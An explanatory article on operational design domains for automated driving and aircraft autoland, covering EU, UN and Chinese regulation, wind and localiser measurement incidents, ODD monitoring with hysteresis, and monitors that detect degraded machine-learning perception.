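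Engineers can instead derive the ODD from driving data. They record the conditions on many journeys and how well the system performed, and an algorithm draws a boundary around the conditions in which it performed acceptably. Whether that boundary includes a rare combination depends on how the algorithm treats gaps in the data. Suppose the test cars have driven on dry nights and rainy days but never on a rainy night. If the algorithm sets limits at the highest and lowest recorded values of each attribute, it permits rainy nights without any test of them, which is the same mistake as specifying a separate limit for each attribute. If it stays close to the recorded combinations, it excludes rainy nights until someone tests them.

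Exclusion is the safer default, but it rules out many harmless combinations, and collecting the missing data can take a very long time. If a combination occurs in one driving hour in 10,000, the test fleet has to drive about 3 million hours to collect 300 hours of it. Even 300 hours without a failure would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about one per 100 hours.

A probabilistic model estimates how often each combination of conditions occurs and how likely the system is to fail in it, without having to classify every combination as "permitted" or "excluded". If a combination occurs in one hour in 100,000 and the system has a 10% chance of failing in that hour, that combination contributes one failure per million hours. The manufacturer can use these figures to decide which gaps to investigate first.

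For combinations that nobody has observed, however, the figures depend on the model's assumptions. Suppose heavy rain and strong crosswinds each occur 1% of the time. If the model treats them as independent, the predicted rate of both together is one hour in 10,000. But if storms tend to bring both, and half the hours with heavy rain also have strong crosswinds, the true rate is one hour in 200, which is 50 times higher.

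A written boundary helps with approval because an inspector can read it and test on both sides of it. Data and probabilities are more useful for finding where that boundary is wrong.

### What the authorities require

The main European rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which the Commission amended in March 2026. The UN's vehicle forum adopted two texts on automated driving on 24 June 2026, and China published a mandatory national standard the following month. As of early December 2026, they stand as follows:

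| Rules | Vehicles covered | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Fully automated vehicles in defined areas, on fixed routes between hubs, or parking themselves | In force |
| UN Regulation No 185 | Automated cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles | Draft, with objections possible until the end of January 2027 |
| UN Global Technical Regulation No 26 | Automated road vehicles | Adopted, but each country decides how to bring it into national law |
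| China's GB 44721:2026 | Level 3 and Level 4 cars, buses and lorries | Published, applying to new types from 1 July 2027 and all types from 1 July 2028 |

In the **European Union**, Regulation 2022/1426 covers type approval, in which an authority approves a design before the manufacturer sells vehicles built to it. Level 3 motorway features, such as the one in the example, instead come under an older UN rule on automated lane keeping, Regulation No 157.

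The manufacturer sets the conditions and boundaries of the operational design domain (ODD). The system must be able to recognise rain and snow, fog, light levels, the time of day, lane markings, the category of road and, where relevant, the geographical area. The regulation sets no thresholds for these, so one manufacturer may exclude all snow while another accepts light snow. Each system must still detect when conditions fall outside its own ODD, and anticipate when they are about to.

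The manufacturer also has to show that the system poses no "unreasonable risk", which the regulation defines by comparison with a manually driven vehicle in similar service. A footnote suggests one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative target. As with autoland, the standard covers more than average risk. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025), guidance written mainly at the Commission's research centre, quotes requirements that the system must not increase risk either overall or in any safety-relevant scenario.

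The manufacturer carries out most of the tests. According to Ciuffo and colleagues, the authority mainly checks that evidence, agrees the range of test conditions and chooses which tests to conduct or witness. The authority cannot approve a system on simulation alone. The manufacturer can leave out any of the regulation's standard test scenarios that lie outside the ODD. A narrower ODD therefore means less testing, but the system then has more boundaries to recognise on the road.

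Until 2026, manufacturers could register no more than 1,500 vehicles of each fully automated type per year in the EU. With the March amendment, the European Commission began to lift this limit, starting with automated valet parking systems, which operate at very low speeds and which it considered ready for large-scale production. The amendment caps their speed at 30 km/h and lets them start or finish a trip only in a parking space or a designated handover area. The manufacturer's operating manual must also include a process for assessing planned changes to the ODD, such as a new car park layout.

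The United Nations forum adopted two texts because its members belong to two different treaties. Under the 1958 Agreement, countries recognise each other's type approvals, and Regulation No 185 would add automated driving to that system. The 1998 Agreement also accommodates countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. According to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, countries in this agreement are expected to begin bringing all or part of such a text into national law. A country that decides it cannot must give the forum its reasons in writing.

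Regulation No 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the countries in the 1958 Agreement of the draft on 30 July 2026, which started a six-month objection period. The regulation will be adopted unless more than one-fifth of those countries object. If adopted, it will enter into force that day for all of them except those that have objected or have said they will not apply it from that date.

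Both texts are less prescriptive than EASA's requirements for autoland. The working group's Japanese co-chair said at a forum meeting in March, summarised on the page for UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), that they rely less on strict tests with pass marks than on the manufacturer's safety management, its monitoring of vehicles in service, and a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The manufacturer has to describe the ODD and, as Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026) explains, use the safety case to show that it has identified the hazards and validated the system for its intended scope. The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and real roads.

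Under the UN texts, an ODD belongs to a *feature*, which is one particular use of the automated driving system. A car with a motorway feature and a parking feature therefore has two ODDs, and a condition within one ODD may be outside the other.

How an authority should check all this is less settled. A British paper from September 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, reports that some requirements in Regulation No 185 have no matching assessment provisions, and vice versa. The description of the ODD is also listed for a second phase of work, with proposals due by January 2029. The forum plans to adopt guidance on interpreting the regulation in March 2027, about two months after the regulation could enter into force.

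**China.** GlobalAutoRegs lists the publication date of GB 44721:2026 as 30 July 2026, the same day as the UN notification. In January, China's representative told the UN working party that the national rules build on the draft Global Technical Regulation and add more detailed provisions. Meeting the UN text may therefore not be enough to meet the Chinese standard.

### Whether a new city needs a new approval

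Suppose a company has EU approval for automated taxis in one city and wants to expand to a second, where the roads, speeds and weather all fall within its ODD. Experts advising on the EU and UN rules disagree on whether the company needs its approval changed.

Ciuffo and colleagues write that when a manufacturer adds a location to the ODD, the approval must change too, possibly after further tests. They point out that the EU's definition of an ODD includes geographical restrictions, and that the evidence must show the system complies in the actual places where it will operate. Once the approval covers a place, the system's driving should need no more tests there. A city may still set conditions for the taxi service as a whole, but these should not duplicate the EU requirements. Their guidance is not legally binding.

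The draft UN guidance is more flexible. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) summarises a July proposal to confirm wording that had been in square brackets, which mark text not yet agreed. Under this wording, a new area within the existing ODD might not require a change to the ODD, provided the manufacturer has considered the conditions there. The manufacturer has to amend the safety case if traffic laws or the behaviour of road users differ from those for which it has shown that the system can comply.

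WMG noted that an operational design domain (ODD) does not define how people drive. Two cities can have the same roads, weather and traffic density, but pedestrians in only one of them routinely walk between queuing cars. Comparing the cities' ODD attributes would not reveal this difference.

National borders also matter under the UN approach. GlobalAutoRegs lists a proposal under which manufacturers would contact the authorities only in territories where they intend to sell or operate the system. They would need a revised approval to operate elsewhere later.

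The disagreement is about whether a place is itself a condition or only stands for the conditions found there. If an ODD could describe everything relevant, the name of the city would add nothing. It would also make little sense to amend a motorway lorry's approval for every new stretch of road. But ODDs are never complete, and a new city may differ in a way nobody thought to list. Aviation has had the same problem. Airbus had a list of airports where some aircraft could not use autoland, and no description of the runways would have been enough to work out which airports belonged on it.

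This is a good reason to examine each new city before service begins, and both approaches expect the manufacturer to do so. They differ mainly in whether an authority must also approve the result first. Its approval is most valuable for the first few cities, when neither the manufacturer nor the authority knows what the ODD has left out.

### Reporting after approval

Since nobody can test every combination beforehand, the rules also require manufacturers to learn from vehicles in use. According to Sidley, the draft Global Technical Regulation requires manufacturers to monitor their systems, investigate safety-relevant occurrences, report them to the authorities and update their hazard analysis with what they learn.

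In the EU, while the automated driving system is active, the vehicle has to record events including collisions, failures, emergency manoeuvres and the start of any manoeuvre to reach a minimal risk condition (MRC). The European Commission requires each record to include the position, the time to within a second, the software version and, where appropriate, the reason.

The list has no separate entry for leaving the ODD. If the system detects an exit, it begins a manoeuvre to reach an MRC, and the vehicle records that event. If it misses the exit, it may keep driving without triggering anything on the list. The manufacturer would have to find the exit another way, such as by comparing the vehicle's route with weather records. These undetected exits would reveal the most about weaknesses in the ODD or in the system's monitoring.

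According to GlobalAutoRegs, UN drafters have been working on example situations and metrics for operation outside the operational design domain (ODD), as part of their guidance on what manufacturers should report. As a compromise on wording, one proposal replaced "violation" of the ODD with "failure to meet the ODD conditions". The guidance will also include templates for short-term and periodic reports, and thresholds for deciding which occurrences are critical.

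Crashes are too rare to reveal most problems quickly, so manufacturers can also track warning signs such as short following distances. In October 2026, the European Commission presented a test of such indicators on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The time remaining before a collision scored 0.832. The data come from human drivers, so the same indicators may work less well for automated vehicles, which fail in different ways.

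### Why driver assistance has "system boundaries"

UN Regulation No 171, in force since September 2024, covers Level 2 driver assistance. It calls the limits of these systems "system boundaries" and reserves the term "operational design domain" (ODD) for automated driving systems. UNECE explains that only an automated driving system can manage every situation reasonably expected within its ODD without the driver's input. SAE's definition of an ODD also covers Level 2 systems, so the regulators chose to make this distinction. It avoids suggesting that a driver-assistance system can cope without the driver within its limits.

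The boundaries are "verifiable or measurable limits or conditions" that the manufacturer establishes. Some, such as a maximum speed, limit when the system is designed to help. Others, such as heavy spray, affect how well it works. The definition does not require the car itself to do the measuring, so the regulation can allow boundaries that the system cannot detect. For example, an inspector can measure visibility in fog even if the car's cameras cannot.

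The regulation relies on the driver to make up for this, which UNECE acknowledges is a weakness. The better a system works, the more a driver is likely to trust it and the less closely they may supervise it. The system has to check that the driver's hands are on the wheel, their eyes are on the road, or both, but it cannot directly detect whether the driver is paying attention. A driver who has stopped paying attention may therefore pass the checks while the car enters fog that it has not recognised.

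Manufacturers also have to monitor these systems in service. A crash while the system is switched on counts as "safety-critical" if someone needs medical help or an airbag inflates. "On" includes an inactive mode, in which the system has detected that it is outside its boundaries and is no longer steering or controlling speed. A manufacturer therefore cannot exclude a crash just because the system stopped assisting shortly before the impact.

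## Measuring outside conditions against the written limits

A written limit has an effect only if a person or machine compares it with the conditions outside. In an automated driving system, the ODD monitor makes this comparison while the vehicle drives. In an airliner, the crew does most of this work by checking a wind report against the limits in the manual. The comparison is simple, but getting measurements for the right place and time is much harder.

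### The comparison

The monitor takes a measured value for each attribute in the ODD, tests it against the permitted range and combines the results:

inside = (*x*₁ ∈ *P*₁) AND (*x*₂ ∈ *P*₂) AND … AND (*x*ₙ ∈ *P*ₙ)

Here *x*₁ is the measured value of the first attribute, such as rainfall, and *P*₁ is the range the ODD permits for it. A single failed test makes the whole result "outside". If the permitted speed depends on rainfall, the monitor needs the rainfall measurement before it can test the speed.

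A monitor that reports only whether conditions are inside or outside the operational design domain (ODD) would give no warning before the system leaves it. Designers can add a third result, "near the edge", for when every value is within its limits but at least one is close to a limit. For example, if the ODD permits less than 7.5 mm/h of rain and the designer chooses a margin of 1 mm/h, a reading of 4 mm/h is inside, 7 mm/h is near the edge and 8 mm/h is outside.

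An operational design domain (ODD) with more attributes produces more false alarms. If the system wrongly judges each of 20 attributes to be outside its limits once per 1,000 hours, the vehicle gets a false alarm about every 50 hours.

A machine cannot enforce a limit on a condition it cannot measure. If an ODD excludes black ice but the car cannot detect it, the formula has no value for *x*. If the software treats the missing value as acceptable, the limit has no effect, and if it treats the value as unacceptable, the feature never switches on. The manufacturer can leave the check to a person, as the UN rules for driver assistance allow, or substitute something the car can measure. For example, a minimum air temperature of 4°C would prevent the feature from being used on most icy roads, but also on many dry ones.

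### Wind at the runway

An autoland crosswind limit looks easy to check because every large airport measures wind. But a crew can get several different winds for the same landing:

| Source | What the figure represents | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Routine weather report (METAR) | 10-minute average | Airport sensors |
| Tower or recorded airport broadcast | 2-minute average, with the peak of the last 10 minutes as the gust | Airport sensors |
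| Aircraft's flight management system | 30-second average | The air the aircraft has just flown through |
| Aircraft's inertial system | Nearly instantaneous, updated about 10 times a second | The air around the aircraft |

The Flight Safety Foundation's *Wind Information* (2000) gives these averaging periods and adds that the airport's sensors may be far from the touchdown zone. Local equipment also differs. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) found "wide variability between sites" in how wind data reach American control towers and pilots.

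A METAR gives wind direction relative to true north, while the tower gives it relative to magnetic north, which runway headings also use. Where the two differ by 13 degrees, a pilot who compares a METAR directly with the runway heading could take a 25-knot wind to be 30 degrees off the runway when it is 43 degrees off. The pilot would then calculate a crosswind of 12.5 knots instead of 17.

After a serious incident at Hamburg in March 2008, EASA launched a research project on gusts near the ground, which NLR carried out. *Strong Gusty Crosswinds* (Rosenkrans, 2013) gives the wind figures for the incident. During the cruise, the crew of an Airbus A320 received a broadcast wind of 23 knots from 280°, gusting to 37. For a runway pointing to about 230°, that is a crosswind of 18 knots, gusting to 28. On final approach, the tower reported 33 knots from 300°, gusting to 47, which is a crosswind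 of 31 knots, gusting to 44. The manual's crosswind figure was 33 knots, gusting to 38. The crew continued with a manual landing, and the left wingtip struck the runway. They climbed away and landed safely on another runway.

The reported gusts were well above the manual's figure, but the investigators found no significant gusts while the pilot was straightening the aircraft for touchdown. They attributed the steep bank partly to the flight controls, which had switched to ground mode when the left wheels touched and then responded less to the sidestick. In other cases NLR examined, however, crews met much stronger wind than they had planned for, often because they had relied on a broadcast from half an hour earlier.

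Gerard van Es, who led the study, told Rosenkrans that many pilots mistake the tower's figure, a two-minute average, for a live measurement. Meteorologists chose this average because it predicts reasonably well the wind an aircraft is about to meet. The sensors are accurate to within 2 to 4%, or at most 1 knot in a 25-knot wind, so they contribute far less error than differences in time and place.

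Some pilots try to get around the averaging by asking the tower for instantaneous readings. In several incidents, a pilot asked for one every ten seconds until a value came in below the company's limit, then landed and ran off the runway. If each reading has a one in five chance of falling below the limit, the chance that at least one of ten independent readings does so is 89%. Readings ten seconds apart are not fully independent, so the real chance is lower, but a pilot who keeps asking is still picking out a lull. NLR advises crews to use the latest averaged report and to assume that the extra wind in a gust blows straight across the runway. With a wind of 20 knots gusting to 30, 40 degrees off the runway, this raises the calculated crosswind in gusts from 19.3 knots to 22.9.

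Wind computed on board has a different weakness. The aircraft's systems measure its speed and heading through the air and its speed and direction over the ground, and calculate the wind from the difference. For example, an aircraft flying at 140 knots that has to point 10 degrees to the left of its path to stay on the centreline is in a crosswind of about 24 knots from the left. This method works only while the air meets the aircraft head-on. Just before touchdown, the pilot or the autoland swings the nose into line with the runway. Heading and path then match, and a calculation that does not correct for the sideways airflow gives a crosswind of zero, whatever the actual crosswind.

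Wind readings also differ because of height. Airport sensors stand 10 metres above the ground, where the wind is usually weaker than it is higher up the approach. *Wind Velocity Reporting*, an article on the aviation-safety site SKYbrary, concludes that neither kind of on-board wind reading has "real value near or on the ground". Some airlines NLR surveyed encouraged pilots to use flight-management wind on approach, while others banned it after nearly losing an aircraft.

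In more than half of the wind-related accidents and incidents NLR analysed, the crosswind was below the value the manufacturer had demonstrated. Far more landings take place in these weaker winds, so the figure does not show that they are more dangerous. But a wind report within the limit is weak evidence that a particular landing will go well, especially as pilots in many of these cases also used the wrong crosswind technique.

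Measured visibility can differ from what a pilot sees. Instruments beside the runway measure how much the air dims or scatters light, and a computer converts the result into a runway visual range. The instruments sample the air close to the ground at a few points. A pilot at 200 feet looks down through the fog at an angle and may see much less than the reported range, or may meet a patch of fog that has drifted between the instruments.

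### A departing aircraft at Munich

The Singapore Airlines Boeing 777 that ran off the runway at Munich on 3 November 2011 was within its wind and visibility limits. The tower reported only 7 knots of wind. Visibility was about 2,000 metres, and the aircraft was approved to land with a runway visual range of 100 metres. The localiser beam was the condition that failed, and no instrument on board could detect the error in time.

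A localiser antenna stands beyond the far end of the runway and transmits two tones towards arriving aircraft. One tone is stronger to the left of the centreline and the other to the right, so a receiver can work out its position from the difference. A large metal object in the beam reflects the signal and changes the balance between the tones. In its report on the accident, the German investigation bureau, BFU (2018), traced the disturbance to a BAE 146-RJ85, a four-engined regional jet that took off just ahead of the 777.

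| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 12:08:13 | The RJ85 begins its take-off run, with the 777 about 2.1 nautical miles from the runway |
| 12:09:02 | The 777's localiser signal becomes irregular at about 110 feet |
| 12:09:10 | At about 30 feet, the signal begins to show a growing deviation to the right, and the aircraft starts to roll left |
| 12:09:16 | The left main wheels touch down, and the captain tries to start an automatic go-around |
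| 12:09:18 | The captain applies right rudder, but the autopilot is still steering |
| 12:09:23 | The aircraft leaves the left side of the runway at 123 knots |
| 12:09:26 | The pilots' force on the pedals disconnects the autopilot, and the aircraft swings right |
| 12:09:51 | It stops in the grass on the other side |

The go-around failed because the software treats an aircraft as landed, and disables the automatic go-around, once the landing gear is less than 2 feet above the runway and either main gear carries weight. The captain apparently pressed the go-around buttons just as the left wheels touched. The crew had prepared for an automatic go-around and did not disconnect the autopilot in time. Both pilots judged that climbing away by hand would be more dangerous than staying on the ground.

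Several safeguards could have caught the bad signal. The 777 carried three localiser receivers, but all three received the same distorted beam, so their readings matched and the aircraft showed no fault. Comparing receivers can reveal a broken receiver but not an error in the signal they share. The airport's monitors measured the beam from fixed positions on the ground, and the disturbance was too brief for them to register. The autopilot also had a monitor that could recognise interference, ignore the localiser and hold the aircraft steady using inertial data, but on this landing the autopilot followed the bent beam. The first irregularity appeared only 14 seconds before touchdown, and the steady deviation began only six seconds before touchdown.

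The tower could have prevented the disturbance by spacing departures further apart. Munich had been using low-visibility procedures until about 11:00, which had caused delays, and the controller was now releasing departures as closely as the rules allowed. German rules required wider spacing at a runway visual range of 600 metres or less, or a cloud base of 200 feet. The cloud base was 300 feet, but the airline's manual recommended an autoland whenever it was 500 feet or lower. When the cloud base was between 200 and 500 feet, the airline was therefore advising crews to rely on the beam even though controllers had no duty to space departures to protect it.

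The BFU listed the crew's decision as an immediate cause and the manual's recommendation as a systemic one. The crew knew the full protections were not in force, and the manual told them to guard the controls. But the air traffic provider said the controller would have held the RJ85 if he had known about the autoland, and restoring the wider spacing would have taken little effort. The investigators wanted crews worldwide to announce autolands as standard practice when low-visibility procedures are not in use.

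Telling air traffic control about a planned autoland does not always ensure that controllers will keep the critical area clear. In Australia, the crew of a Boeing 767 freighter announced a practice autoland and assumed that controllers would keep the area clear. ATSB's *767 freighter descended below glideslope after signal interference from taxiing aircraft* reports that the rules did not require this in such good weather. Two Airbus A380s taxied into the area and disturbed the beam that guides the descent, and the 767 sank below its proper path until a controller alerted the crew.

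Airports can also fail to pass information to crews. *Boeing 757-3CQ, G-JMAA, 23 November 2004*, a British AAIB report, describes an aircraft that rolled unexpectedly just before an automatic landing at Manchester because a departing jet had disturbed the localiser. The airport had cancelled its low-visibility procedures shortly before, but nobody had told the crew. The commander disconnected the autopilots and landed safely.

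One condition in the formula is that the airport is protecting the beam. Only the tower knows whether it is, so the crew needs an explicit answer from the tower before treating that condition as met.

### What a car can measure for itself

Some car sensors measure conditions that the ODD limits, but manufacturers often designed them for another purpose. A typical rain sensor shines infrared light into the windscreen and measures how much reflects back, which falls when there are drops on the glass. This is good enough to control the wipers, but it doesn't give the rainfall in millimetres per hour that an ODD limit may specify, because a fast car hits more drops than a parked one and spray from a lorry wets the glass as rain does. A light sensor can measure darkness accurately, but the monitor also needs a clock and a map to tell nightfall from a tunnel.

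Road friction is harder to measure because a car can estimate grip mainly by using it. Braking at 1 m/s² without slipping shows only that the friction coefficient is at least about 0.1. Dry asphalt is around 0.8, but many icy roads also reach 0.1, so gentle driving hardly distinguishes them. Hard braking would give a better estimate, but a car cannot keep braking hard in traffic.

According to Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025), the company's robotaxis in the United States use cameras, radar and lidar, and their software distinguishes snow, slush, ice and normal road surface. The vehicles also draw conclusions from how other road users behave. When the system detects lower traction, it adjusts its speed, acceleration and braking. Heating elements and automatic cleaning keep the sensors clear, but a clean sensor can still perceive badly, so the system needs separate checks of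 how well its sensors perceive.

Each vehicle also acts as a "mobile weather station" and shares its data with the other Waymo vehicles in the city. This partly solves the friction problem, since data from a car that slips at one junction can reach the next car before it arrives there. The first car still gets no warning, and sharing helps most where many cars use the same streets. Waymo describes the inputs its system uses but gives no error rates for surface detection, so its account doesn't show how reliably the system recognises ice.

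### Data from maps, weather services and road operators

Some limits depend on location, and the system can check them with a geofence, a boundary on a digital map. The NDS Association, an industry group that develops map standards, divides this work between a server and the car in its *NDS.Live Specification* (2026). The server collects information about roads, weather and closures, including some that a single car could not obtain, and marks each road or lane ALLOWED or PROHIBITED for a particular system. Permission can depend on the time of day, for example in a lane that changes direction at rush hour.

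The car must not activate the system in a lane marked PROHIBITED, and in a lane marked ALLOWED it must still check conditions with its own sensors. An out-of-date prohibition therefore causes some inconvenience, while an out-of-date permission leaves the sensors as the only check. This is sensible for fog, which the sensors may detect, but it gives less protection against a condition that only the server has data on.

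Weather services cover the whole route, but only coarsely. Weather radar measures rain well above the road. If it updates every five minutes, a car travelling at 110 km/h covers about 9 km between updates, which can be more than the width of a heavy shower.

Road operators know about road works, closures and temporary speed limits, and some have roadside instruments that measure fog or the temperature of the road surface. *Implementation aspects of Distributed ODD attribute Value Awareness* (Vreeswijk, Khastgir and colleagues, 2023), from a project for European road authorities, examines how to share such data in practice. In this approach, vehicles, road operators and others each supply the ODD values they are best placed to know. The data can back up the car's sensors or cover attributes the car cannot sense.

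A monitor can use an outside value only if the value comes with the time and place of measurement. If no fog warning arrives, the road may be clear, the nearest instrument may be 20 km away, or the connection may have failed. Treating a missing warning as "no fog" would repeat the 767 crew's mistake. The operator can avoid this by regularly sending a positive report, such as "visibility 800 metres at 14:05", and the monitor can treat the value as missing once the report is too old.

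### Conditions close to the limit

Every measurement is somewhat noisy, which becomes a problem when conditions stay close to a limit. Suppose an ODD requires at least 200 metres of visibility, and the car takes a reading every second with a random error whose standard deviation is 10 metres. If the true visibility is exactly 200 metres, half the readings fall below the limit. If the errors are independent, the monitor would switch between reporting conditions as inside and outside the limit about 30 times a minute.

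Engineers prevent this by using separate thresholds for leaving and returning, a technique called hysteresis. In this example, the system might stop operating when a reading falls below 220 metres and become available again only when one exceeds 280:

| Visibility reading | One threshold at 200 m | Exit below 220 m, return above 280 m |
|---|---|---|
| 290 m | Inside | Inside |
| 230 m | Inside | Inside |
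| 205 m | Inside | Outside |
| 195 m | Outside | Outside |
| 206 m | Inside | Outside |
| 198 m | Outside | Outside |
| 240 m | Inside | Outside |
| 285 m | Inside | Inside |

The single threshold changes the result four times, and the pair changes it twice. The worst case for the pair is a steady visibility of 250 metres, halfway between the thresholds, where the monitor switches only if a reading is wrong by more than 30 metres. That happens about once in 740 readings, so the monitor would switch about once every 12 minutes instead of every two seconds.

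The 20 metres between the exit threshold and the written limit are a safety margin. At a true visibility of 200 metres, only about one reading in 44 would be above 220. The drawback is that the system sometimes stays off in permitted conditions, as it does at 240 metres in the table. Neither the margin nor the second threshold helps much if the sensor always reads 50 metres too high.

Averaging also reduces noise, but it delays the result. The mean of the last ten readings has a random error of only about 3 metres. But if the car drives into a fog bank and visibility falls by 10 metres every second, that mean is about 45 metres too high. When the mean is 220 metres, the true visibility is 175, already below the limit. The two-minute wind average also lags when the wind is rising.

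Brettin and colleagues describe a less visible problem, in which the true conditions keep crossing the boundary and the monitor misses it. In their examples, the ODD ends at a network delay of 250 milliseconds or a humidity of 90%, and the actual value hovers around that limit. The vehicle could leave and re-enter its ODD many times while appearing to drive normally. If a fault occurs while it is outside, whether it can stop safely may be "a matter of luck". Brettin and colleagues do not estimate how often this happens, and they leave the analysis of such switching to future work. A wider margin would reduce the number of missed exits, because the monitor would report an exit before conditions reach the real boundary.

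Information about the route ahead gives the system more time than a margin can. A car travelling at 110 km/h reaches road works about four seconds after its sensors detect them 120 metres away. If a map or road operator reports them 2 km ahead, the car has about 65 seconds. Since forecasts can be wrong, a cautious design might start preparing for an exit when fog is forecast but require measurements before making the system available again.

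A change in the weather can also make the car's current position unsafe even though the new weather is within the ODD. *Safety Implications of transitioning through ODDs*, from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, considers a car following another on a motorway when rain begins. Suppose, using invented figures, that both cars are travelling at 110 km/h and the automated car needs half a second to react. On a dry road, if it can brake at 5 m/s² and the car ahead at 8 m/s², it needs a gap of about 50 metres. If rain reduces those braking rates to 4 and 7 m/s², it needs about 65 metres, so a 50-metre gap that was safe before the rain is now about 15 metres too short.

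Braking gently at 1 m/s² would make the gap safe again in just under two seconds, if the car ahead kept its speed. Fraunhofer proposes checking both how long this recovery takes and whether the car could still avoid a collision if the one in front braked hard in the meantime. If either check fails, the car should begin a manoeuvre to reach a minimal risk condition. The recovery cannot start until the monitor detects the rain, so a rain measurement that arrives ten seconds late leaves the car at an unsafe distance for ten seconds longer.

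## Detecting that the system's own perception has degraded

An ODD monitor doesn't check whether the vehicle's cameras and software can still make out the road. Suppose a car is on a permitted motorway at a permitted speed, in daylight and dry weather, when low sun shines into its front camera and hides a stationary van. The car meets every condition in its ODD, but it may drive into the van.

Glare is one possible cause. Hodge and colleagues also list blurred cameras, worn mountings that let a sensor vibrate, and fog or rain heavier than the designers expected. Other problems arise because developers have few training examples of situations that are expensive or dangerous to record. In all these cases, the system receives images unlike those it learned from, although the correct answer has not changed. For example, a model trained on daytime images may not detect a pedestrian at night.

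Degradation detection is the engineering term for a system's check on its own perception. It is difficult because the component that fails is often the one that has to report the failure. Object-detection software produces a list of the objects it has found. That list is empty when the road is empty, but also when glare hides the only vehicle on it. Most detectors attach a confidence score to each object they find, but a missed vehicle has no score, so a check for low confidence cannot reveal it.

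More sensors of the same kind help little. Several cameras pointing into the same fog can all give the same wrong result, as the three localiser receivers did on the Boeing 777 at Munich. A useful check needs information that fog or glare affects differently. Radar passes through fog much better than light does, so a van that appears on radar but not on camera suggests a problem with the camera. The system can also check the camera against a map. If a clean camera normally detects a particular road sign from 150 metres away but today first detects it at 60 metres, something has shortened the camera's range.

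### Three kinds of monitor

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) compares three kinds of monitor on a vision-based landing task. A machine-learning model finds the runway in images from a camera on the aircraft, and the system calculates the aircraft's position from where the runway appears.

| Monitor | What it examines | What it should catch |
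|---|---|---|
| ODD monitor | Position, weather and other operating conditions | Operation outside the written limits |
| Out-of-distribution monitor | The image, before the model processes it | Permitted conditions that look unlike the training data |
| Model-scope monitor | The model's internal values or its output | Images that the model gets wrong, including familiar ones |

The model's *scope* is the set of images on which it gives the right answer. Nobody can write this set down, because that would require knowing the right answer for every possible image. A model-scope monitor therefore looks for signs that the model is making a mistake.

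Researchers often call both the second and third kinds out-of-distribution detection. Dario and colleagues separate them because a strange value inside the model could come from an unusual image or from the model misreading an ordinary one. A test for unfamiliarity is only a rough guide to errors, because models sometimes handle unfamiliar images well and sometimes fail on familiar ones.

The ODD monitor in the landing study checks six values. The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees, and no more than 4 degrees to either side of the approach path. Its pitch, roll and yaw must also stay within fixed ranges, such as 10 degrees of roll to either side. The monitor outputs only pass or fail, using the written limits as its thresholds.

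The out-of-distribution monitor calculates four properties of each image: brightness, colour saturation, entropy (how varied the pixels are) and the amount of edge detail. For each property, it uses a curve called a beta distribution, fitted to the values in the training images, with a threshold that cuts off the extremes, such as the outermost 1%. The monitor rejects an image if any of the four values falls outside its range. For example, if nearly all training images have a brightness between 0.3 and 0.7, it rejects a hazy image at 0.75, even if the model could have found the runway in it.

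**The model-scope monitor** examines the numbers that the model calculates just before its final output. The researchers collected these numbers for the training images in which the model had found the runway correctly, and sorted them into groups. Each group defines a box that runs from the lowest to the highest value of each number, and the edges of the boxes are the thresholds. The monitor rejects a new detection if it lies outside every box. For example, if a group's first number ranges from 2 to 5 and its second from −1 to 1, a detection with the values 4 and 3 lies outside that group's box because 3 is above 1.

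Other model-scope monitors reject low-confidence detections, compare the outputs of several models, or check whether the detected runway suddenly jumps or disappears between successive images.

### How the monitors performed on landing images

The researchers took a public collection of 12,212 synthetic training images made with Google Earth Studio and kept the roughly 64% that satisfied the ODD's position and attitude limits. They trained a small object detector, YOLOv5-n, on 6,410 images of 22 runways and used 1,458 images of five other runways for validation. They tested it on 2,212 images of 79 runways that it had never processed.

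The model had to draw a rectangle around the runway. The researchers counted it as correct only if the area it shared with the true rectangle was at least 70% of the area the two covered together. By this strict standard, the model was wrong on 20.2% of the test images. The monitors changed the results as follows, with the first three columns given as percentages of all test images:

| Monitor | Wrong and rejected | Wrong but accepted | Correct but rejected | Errors among accepted images |
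|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model-scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

The last column, calculated from the others, is the least encouraging. Together, the monitors rejected about 41% of the images, yet the model was wrong on nearly 18% of those they accepted. Rejecting images at random would have left an error rate of 20.2%, so the ODD and out-of-distribution monitors were barely better than chance at detecting the model's errors. The model-scope monitor was more selective, rejecting images on which the model was wrong 38% of the time.

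These figures are weak evidence that the monitors complement one another. Dario and colleagues draw that conclusion because the combined monitors catch almost as many errors as the sum of their separate gains. But three monitors that rejected images at random, at the same rates, would together have caught errors on about 8.6% of all images, compared with 9.7% for the real ones.

The comparison slightly undervalues the ODD monitor, which is meant to keep the system within conditions where the manufacturer has evidence that it works. Rejecting an image from outside those conditions is correct even if the model happened to find the runway. The researchers also chose simple monitors to illustrate the three categories, and they acknowledge that the combined system rejects too many good images for safety-critical use.

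In a second experiment, they degraded the test images with excess brightness, two kinds of blur, fog and random noise, each at three strengths. The written ODD ruled out fog, but the images came with no weather data, so the ODD monitor had nothing to check. It fell to the out-of-distribution monitor to catch a condition that the written limits already excluded. Four of the results show how differently the monitors behave:

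| Test images | Model wrong | Out-of-distribution monitor rejects | Model-scope monitor rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undegraded | 20.2% | 19.1% | 10.6% |
| Strongest fog | 29.3% | 94.7% | 17.0% |
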